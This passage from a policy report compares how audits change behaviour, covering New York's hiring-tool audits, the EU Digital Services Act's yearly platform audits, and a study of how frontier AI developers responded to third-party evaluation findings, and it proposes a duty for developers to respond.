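DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. There is little sign so far that the audits have made hiring fairer. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology said the law seemed too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

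The law has probably changed some employers' behaviour, though. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had avoided the tools altogether. Another employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them for all jobs except those in New York. Applicants can't know whether avoiding the tools helped them, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

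### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check how a service removes illegal content, handles complaints, recommends posts, labels adverts, protects children and assesses the wider risks it creates. These are mostly process audits, but they also cover algorithms, such as the one that decides which video a user sees next.

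Auditors get broad access. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a company has to let them see all the data they need and give them access to its computer systems, staff and premises. For each duty in the act, the auditor then reaches one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company used to measure its own compliance.
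- "Negative" means that it didn't comply.

Any of these requires the auditor to have "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. This is a very strict rule. Suppose a service has 70 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all is

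0.94⁷⁰ ≈ 1.3%.

Real failures tend to cluster, so the true chance of avoiding a negative opinion would be higher, but most companies can still expect one. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative than the overall opinion.

#### The results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it isn't neutral, but readers can check its counts against the published reports.

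| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published their audits by December 2025. Unlike in New York, outsiders could see that these audits were missing, because the Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit.

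Audit results improved greatly on some duties. In 2024, auditors gave negative conclusions on the rules about recommendation algorithms to between 13% and 25% of services, depending on the rule. A year later they gave none, though many services still didn't explain well enough how much weight their algorithms gave to different factors. Results worsened on the duty to tell people promptly what the service decided about content they reported and how to challenge that decision, with negative conclusions rising from 15% to 43%.

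It is hard to know how much of this reflects real changes at the companies. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), Wikipedia complied with all 77 of its duties in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. It kept the same auditor, so either its compliance got much worse in a year or, perhaps more likely, the auditor became stricter.

The auditors also had to work out for themselves what many of the duties meant. Zornetta found that most auditors in the first round relied heavily on the companies' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that on the broadest duties, to assess and reduce risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented procedure. For example, a company must assess these risks before launching a feature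 that could critically affect them. Several auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but didn't say whether a particular feature should already have been assessed.

#### Where auditors declined to conclude

Auditors have often declined to judge compliance with duties that the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest services, was already investigating. A trade group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised them to decline, arguing that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In 2024, auditors gave no verdict for this reason on 14 duties at Facebook, 14 at Instagram, 19 at the online marketplace AliExpress and six at TikTok.

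The practice leaves the public without an auditor's opinion on some of the most serious questions. In 2024, for example, AliExpress's auditor gave no conclusion on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks it created. The Commission later found that AliExpress had not, and fined it €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

In 2024, auditors could not reach a conclusion on 30 of Booking.com's duties and 18 of the fashion retailer Zalando's because evidence was missing, not because of any investigation. Zalando's auditor had the same problem in 2025. These gaps can be useful findings, because a company that can't show an auditor what it did may not know what it did.

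In 2024 FTI Consulting, the auditor for X (formerly Twitter), ignored the trade group's advice and gave negative conclusions on some of X's risk duties. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI found, among other things, that X treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it could also create risk. X refused to follow the recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation. It then hired a different firm, BDO, which followed the trade group's advice.

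In 2025, X received no negative conclusions on individual duties, but BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the many open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. A reader who compared only X's conclusions on individual duties for the two years could easily think the company had fixed its problems.

#### What followed

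A company whose audit isn't fully positive has to respond within a month. The act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires it to "take due account" of the auditor's recommendations with the aim of carrying them out. The company publishes a report on what it will do and has to justify any recommendation it rejects. The next year's auditor can then check whether it did what it said it would. The 2025 audit of the Play app store, published by Google (2025), has a separate category for failures the company has since corrected.

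A company can still refuse, but the duty makes its refusal visible. In the latest round of reports, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). It argued that checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected that argument and found, for the second year running, that Pornhub had failed in its duty to protect minors.

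Scott and Jahangir also found signs of progress. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which they hadn't done the year before. The companies were responding to a clearer criterion, and the audits may have had little to do with the change. The criteria are vaguer for threats to elections and public debate, and the campaign group Liberties found no meaningful progress on those threats between the companies' first two sets of risk reports.

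Only the Commission can punish a company, and it relies on its own legal findings to do so. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, it also fined AliExpress, which had to submit a plan by 20 October 2026 for correcting its failures and could face further penalties if it doesn't comply with the decision. Audits may have given the Commission useful background in such cases, but there is no good evidence that they caused the fines.

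This kind of audit will soon be tried on a chatbot under the act. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, and the service has until the end of December to meet the extra duties. Under the Commission's timetable, ChatGPT's first audit report should be due about a year after that. The auditor will judge ChatGPT against the DSA's duties, not OpenAI's own framework for dangerous abilities.

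### Findings about frontier models

Nobody has a comparable set of audits for frontier AI, but outsiders have published many evaluations of it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines whether companies acted on them. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

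The researchers classed a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a serious hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on who could use it.

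The study counted a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator tells a company in May that a certain kind of question gets past its filter. In June the company blocks such questions but announces only that it has "improved safety". The study would count this as no documented response, as it would if the company had made the same announcement and done nothing.

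Companies can have good reasons for not publicizing a fix. A detailed description might help attackers find a similar weakness, and a fix may address several reports at once, including results from the company's own tests. The public may never hear about many problems that developers correct before release. A company may also have investigated a finding and reasonably concluded that it was wrong.

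Companies publicly responded to at least 25 of the 179 findings (14%), but the share that led to some action could be much higher. We therefore can't determine from the study how often companies ignored a finding. A documented response also doesn't guarantee that the fix worked.

The figures still matter, because a missing record is a problem for anyone outside the company. A hospital that wants to use a model can read about a serious fault but usually can't find out whether the developer has corrected it. The researchers also found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

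### A duty to respond

One remedy would be to require developers to respond to each serious finding, as large platforms must under the DSA. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stronger version for AI. A company would document what it had done and why, and send this to the auditor and the body that supervises auditors. The auditor would then retest the system and check that the correction hadn't caused related faults.

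The second test should include new questions, because a company could block the ones it already knows without fixing the underlying fault. Raji and Buolamwini's second test was valuable because it measured whether the products had improved, rather than relying on the companies' announcements, though new photographs would have made it more convincing.

The public also needs to see enough of the original finding to judge the response. GovAI says a detailed report helps readers decide whether a company's planned actions address the problem, because a brief summary may omit context they need. It also warns that if a developer can withdraw from an assessment, the public may learn only that a review took place.

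A duty to respond should let a company reject a recommendation, since auditors make mistakes and a recommended safeguard might block useful work while doing little for safety. But the company should have to give its reasons for doing so, in public where it safely can and in full to a regulator where it can't. FTI's dispute with X would have been much more useful if the Commission had quickly decided who was right.

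### What seems to make an audit matter

| | Face analysis | New York hiring tools | DSA audits | Frontier AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Error rates for each group | Impact ratio, with no pass mark | Many duties, some precise and some vague | Varies |
| Who publishes | The researchers | The employer | The platform, by law | Usually the evaluator, sometimes with the developer's approval |
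| Duty to respond | None | None | Within a month | Usually none |
| Enforcement | None | Weak | Fines by the Commission | Almost none |
| What happened next | Errors fell at all three named companies | Few audits appeared, and some employers avoided the tools | Fewer negative conclusions, but some open refusals | Documented responses to 25 of 179 significant findings |

No single feature in the table explains the results. The face-analysis audit and New York's law both used a clear number but had very different effects. One important difference between them was who controlled publication. Microsoft couldn't stop Buolamwini and Gebru from publishing its error rates, whereas a New York employer with a bad impact ratio could keep it private and had little reason to fear a fine.

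It also matters whether outsiders know who should have been audited. They can see which large platforms are missing from a round of DSA audits, but they can't make a similar list of New York employers. A frontier AI law could avoid this problem by requiring the government to publish the names of the developers covered.

The face-analysis case is weak evidence that publicity is enough without enforcement, because the fault was embarrassing, easy to understand and probably fairly cheap to correct, and the companies could sell a better product afterwards. Pornhub has had two years of bad publicity over age checks and has still refused to introduce them across its site, perhaps because they would drive visitors away. The polluting plants in Gujarat made most of their cuts where they had the most to fear from the regulator.

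These are only a few cases from very different industries, so they can't establish how much each feature matters. They do suggest that companies are much more likely to correct a fault voluntarily when doing so costs little. A frontier developer might readily fix a missing signature after an auditor publishes the finding, but it would be less willing to delay a model worth billions of dollars. Regulators will probably need their strongest powers for the findings that are most expensive to act on.
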